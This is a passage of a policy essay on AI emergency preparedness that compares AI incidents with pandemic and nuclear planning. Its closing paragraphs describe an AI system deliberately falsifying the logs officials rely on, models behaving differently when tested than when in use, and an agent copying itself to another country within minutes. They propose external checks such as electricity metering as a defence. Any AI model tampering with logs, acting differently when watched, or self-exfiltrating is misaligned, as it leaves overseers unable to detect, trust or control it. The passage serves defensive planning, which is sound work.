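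Small bodies can't prepare for everything. Mengesha and colleagues covered only 13 capabilities because they lacked staff time, and Katharine Hammond made a similar complaint about pandemic planning in the Cabinet Office. But an AI institute can rely on others for most of the capabilities it would need, as long as it knows who has them, whom to phone at night and who is in charge. RAND's exercise took two hours and required no preparation from players, so even a small institute could run several a year, each on an emergency with a different cause. Keeping a team of specialists on call would be expensive, and governments will have to decide whether to pay for it.

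### How far the comparison with viruses and reactors holds

The hardest objection is that AI may differ too much from viruses and reactors for lessons from pandemic and nuclear planning to apply. Mengesha gives three reasons. AI harms often lack clear boundaries; for example, a cyberattack might also disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. There may be less time to respond. And the nuclear and health systems built up trust over decades, and AI bodies may not have that long.

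The comparison could fail in practice because of speed. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, so some responses would have to be automatic. That brings back the danger of launch on warning. Automatic responses are safest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, such as pausing one company's agents for ten minutes, but people should still decide whether to shut down a power grid.

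A gauge accidentally misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but an AI system might deliberately alter the logs that officials rely on. Somani and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Symptom-based triggers depend on accurate instruments, so deception could make them unreliable. Officials can partly guard against this by checking things that the system can't easily change, such as a data centre's electricity use as measured by the power company.

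Precedents involving people are more useful here than those involving viruses or pipes. Khan's network falsified its cargo papers, and informants exposed it after the official accounts had not revealed it. But Khan needed months to make and ship centrifuge parts, while a software agent could copy itself to another country in the minutes it takes to phone a duty officer.
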